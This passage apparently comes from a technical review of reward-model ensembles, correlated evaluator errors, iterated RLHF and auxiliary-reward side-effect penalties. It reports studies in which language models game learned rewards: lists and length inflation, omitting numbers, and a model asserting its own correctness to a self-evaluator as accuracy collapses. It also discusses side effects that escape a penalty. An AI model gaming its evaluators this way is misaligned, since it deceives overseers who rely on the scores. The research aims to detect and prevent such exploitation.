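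Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human preference data and pretrained their reward models from scratch, which let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of one kind had separate pretraining runs, while members of the other shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for the final training on preferences. On a summarization task with best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen by the ensemble with separate pretraining beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Worst-case aggregation did worse than the other rules overall, though it slightly beat the mean with smaller reward models on this task.

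Under reinforcement learning, even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models rewarded some obvious flaws. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the language model's answers were lists. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led the model to omit numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

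Eisenstein and colleagues also compared two judges by scoring the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a language model not trained on those data. They found more overoptimization when the language model was the judge.

### Why the members fail together

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the shared flaws by extrapolation. Optimization pushes the language model towards responses unlike any in the preference data, and there all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in a formula. Write each member's error on a response as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $k$ members and the $u_j$ are independent of it and of one another. The variance of the mean error is then

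$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u_j)}{k}.$$

Adding members to the ensemble reduces only the second term. The first term also can't be detected from the members' scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their disagreement unchanged. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a response is good or every member overrates it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own method, which uses disagreement to find bad responses.

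Shared errors can be large even across different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language models grading the same answers had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them worth only 2.18 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors. (Where the standard of correctness is itself a learned judge, such figures can exaggerate the problem. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the standard looks exactly like an error all the members share.)

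Nobody was optimizing against those panels, but the limit on selection bias from the theory of an optimizing agent gives an idea of what would happen if someone did. The table applies this limit to the best of 12,500 candidates and gives the results in units of one member's standard error, σ.

| Members $k$ | Worth in independent members, at correlation 0.39 | Limit on bias, independent errors | Limit on bias, correlation 0.39 |
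|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.34σ | 4.34σ |
| 5 | 1.95 | 1.94σ | 3.11σ |
| 30 | 2.44 | 0.79σ | 2.78σ |
| 1,000 | 2.56 | 0.14σ | 2.71σ |

When ensemble members have correlated errors, most of the benefit comes from the first few members. This may be why Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable improvement from three members to four but usually little from four to five. Their result is therefore not evidence that five auxiliary rewards are enough, even though *Conservative Agency* also arrived at five.

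*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the mean, the variance rule and the lowest score are increasingly pessimistic versions of one objective. For an ensemble, the most pessimistic version is worst-case aggregation, which uses the lowest member's score and so still overrates a response that every member overrates. In *Nine Judges*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

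Afrin and Shihab also compared aggregation rules on school mathematics problems. They used five reward models to choose among 32 candidate answers to each of 120 test problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. Ranking candidates by their mean score across the five models led to a correct choice on 10.0% of the problems, and ranking them by their lowest score did so on 10.8%, a difference well within chance. An ensemble of five beat a single model by 2.8 percentage points. The language model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about stronger models.

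The collapse in true performance is easiest to see where answers are either right or wrong. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator model would answer "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then dropped sharply with longer training while the reward kept rising. Its reasoning became full of unsupported claims that its answer was the only logical one.

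Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families, one of which was still the model in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still declined late in training. Averaging logarithms is a cautious rule because one very low probability sharply reduces the reward. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.001, the combined reward is the same as if all four had put it at 0.18. The model therefore had to produce reasoning that most of the evaluators would score highly, and it succeeded. Outside information did help, as accuracy declined only slightly when the evaluator was given the correct answer for 1% of the prompts.

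### How far this applies to auxiliary rewards

The reward models in an ensemble all estimate the same quantity, which is how good people would find a response. An auxiliary reward is a goal in its own right rather than an estimate, and the quantity of interest is an average over many such goals. If the draws are independent and the Q-values are exact, there is no common error $c$, and the table's column for independent errors applies.

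*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem about how fast an ensemble converges when its members come from a distribution, such as repeated training runs. With many runs, the ensemble's average approaches the average reward model that training produces, which can still be wrong about what people want. An average over many auxiliary rewards instead approaches the quantity being estimated, because POWER and the true AUP penalty are defined as averages over the goal distribution.

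The reward-model experiments therefore understate how well large samples work when values are exact and goals are independent. They apply better to learned Q-values. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained the auxiliary network first and froze it while the agent learned its task, as developers usually do with a reward model. If the agent reaches states unlike those in the network's training data, its penalty depends on how the network extrapolates. Thirty networks trained on the same exploration data may extrapolate in the same way, even if their goals are independent. The advantage of separate pretraining in *Helping or Herding?* suggests that giving each network separate exploration data would help more than giving each a separate random seed.

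When two reward models disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong, but two auxiliary rewards can disagree about an action because it helps one goal and hurts the other. So a designer who wants to use disagreement to catch errors in learned Q-values has to train several networks for the same goal and compare them.

An error is easier to exploit if it works in many situations. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows this with a faulty checker that accepted wrong answers at a fixed rate. The experiment varied only the share of prompts that had the same accepted wrong answer. As that share rose from one in 64 to all of them, true accuracy after training fell from 97.4% to 84.0%. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt showed no such trend, because it couldn't apply an exploit learned on one prompt to another.

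An omitted feature, such as the condition of the carpet, leaves a widespread gap of this kind, since the agent is not penalized for damaging it anywhere. A fixed auxiliary set can have the same weakness. If goals are weighted sums of features, a combination of side effects that cancels on the sampled goals in one room also cancels in every other room, so an agent with one network for all states only has to learn that combination once.

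### Replacing the reward model during training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment closest to redrawing the sample. In each of four rounds, they generated responses with the latest language model, collected new preferences from a gold reward model, trained a new reward model and optimized the language model against it.

In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, every version that reset the language model to its original state each round kept a positive score at the same distance. Training each reward model on all the preferences so far worked best, but even then the improvements shrank after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four.

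Wolf and colleagues also tried ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds. Taking the mean was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, both the mean and the worst-case rule improved substantially and came close to the best method by the fourth round. So worst-case aggregation helped only when the individual models were fairly good.

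Language models that resumed training from their last policy mostly didn't recover, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's outputs, which leaves later training little to learn from. The same could happen to an agent that has spent a long time exploiting a fixed auxiliary set. Replacing the set late in training might not undo what the agent has learned, so it is safer to redraw the set from the start of training or to restart the agent.

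The comparison with redrawn goals isn't exact. Wolf and colleagues chose new data to cover the responses the language model was currently producing, and they also kept the old data. A designer who redraws auxiliary rewards ignores the agent's behaviour and relies instead on the new goals being independent. Some overoptimization after four retrained reward models is therefore weak evidence against drawing thousands of independent goals.

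### From training goals to unseen ones

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises on a set of training tasks to quickly master a new task from the same distribution. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) ask how many training tasks this takes. They describe each task by $d$ numbers and estimate the density of tasks by placing a small bell curve around each of the $n$ training tasks. The agent learns the best policy for the estimated density $\hat f$ instead of the true density $f$.

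If the cost of a step is at most $C_{\max}$ and the agent acts for $T$ steps, replacing $f$ with $\hat f$ changes any policy's average cost by at most $C_{\max}T\,\lVert f-\hat f\rVert_1$, where the last factor is the total area between the two densities. This error can make the chosen policy look too good and the truly best policy look too bad. The chosen policy's regret, meaning its extra cost compared with the best policy, is therefore at most twice that amount. For smooth densities on a bounded set of tasks, Rimon and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-1/n$,

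$$\text{regret} \le \text{constant} \times \left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}.$$

The constant depends on $d$ and the size of the task space but not on $n$. The parameter α, which is at most 1, measures the smoothness of the density.

With α = 1 and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound requires $2^{d+2}$ times as many training tasks, which is 8 times as many when one number describes a task and 4,096 times as many when ten numbers do. Halving the standard error of POWER at one state requires four times as many goals, whatever the dimension. The bound requires a larger increase because it covers every policy at once, including one that happens to suit the training tasks.

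Fully describing even a small environment, with 20 states, 5 actions and 2 possible costs, takes 2,200 transition and cost probabilities, and the bound is useless in that many dimensions. Rimon and colleagues point out that real families of tasks are often much simpler. In one of their examples, the agent must find a goal somewhere on a semicircle, so a single number describes the task even though the agent moves in continuous space. When the tasks lie near a low-dimensional subspace, they prove a bound whose exponent uses the lower dimension. They also added their density estimate to an existing method that learns a compact description of each task, and the agent did better on tasks it hadn't trained on.

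This is an upper limit for one method, so it doesn't show that anyone needs so many tasks. The method also estimates a distribution that designers who draw their own auxiliary rewards already know. Density estimation is useful when the goals come from a short list, such as 30 goals collected from a robot's users, and the designer wants to protect similar goals too.

Suppose each of the 30 goals is a list of 100 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Without smoothing, an agent can find changes whose effects cancel out on all 30 goals, so they have no penalty. If the designer smooths the goals by adding new Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every weight each time the penalty is computed, such a change has an average penalty of 0.16 times its length. The true average over the distribution is 0.80 times its length, so smoothing restores a fifth of the missing penalty.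 More noise would restore more, but it would also protect goals that are less like the ones the users gave.

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent must pursue a new goal without extra training. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder that compresses the rewards of a small number of example states into a description of the goal. They trained an agent to act on these descriptions, using a wide variety of random reward functions and a fixed store of recorded behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, the agent could pursue goals it had never trained on, and it often outperformed earlier zero-shot methods.

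This partly supports the idea behind small auxiliary sets. If practice on random goals prepares an agent for tasks that people designed, random goals must have something in common with those tasks. But Frans and colleagues measured success at each new task, which an agent can achieve with poor value estimates, as in Nikulski and colleagues' gridworld. We therefore can't infer from success at these tasks how many sampled goals give an accurate average.

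Their method could make sampling take much less computation. An agent that already handles arbitrary goals could evaluate a newly drawn auxiliary reward after encoding a few examples of it, without training another network. The designer could then use thousands of goals, or new ones in every episode. But all the values would come from one network, so its errors would be common to many goals, much like $c$ in an ensemble.

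### Unseen goals and gaps an optimizer finds

The test goals in the generalization experiments don't depend on what the agent has learned, so those that suit it badly do so by chance. Best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning, by contrast, favour the responses whose scores are most inflated. A method can therefore do well on unseen goals and still have weaknesses that an optimizer would find.

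With 30 goals and 100 weights, the two tests can differ widely. Even if the agent has found a side effect that cancels on all 30 goals, a single new goal from the same distribution has a 92% chance of changing in value by at least a tenth of the side effect's length. Held-out goals are therefore very good at exposing this kind of exploitation in a finished policy.

New goals can't expose an error that they share with the old ones, such as a network's overestimate of every plan that needs the sticky door. Checking for such errors takes evidence from outside the network, like the correct answers that Rentschler and Roberts supplied for 1% of their prompts. For an auxiliary Q-value, the designer can put an agent in the relevant state, let it pursue the auxiliary goal and add up the reward it collects. If the average over repeated runs is well below the network's estimate, either the estimate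 is too high or the agent isn't pursuing the goal as well as it could. If the average is well above the estimate, the estimate is too low.
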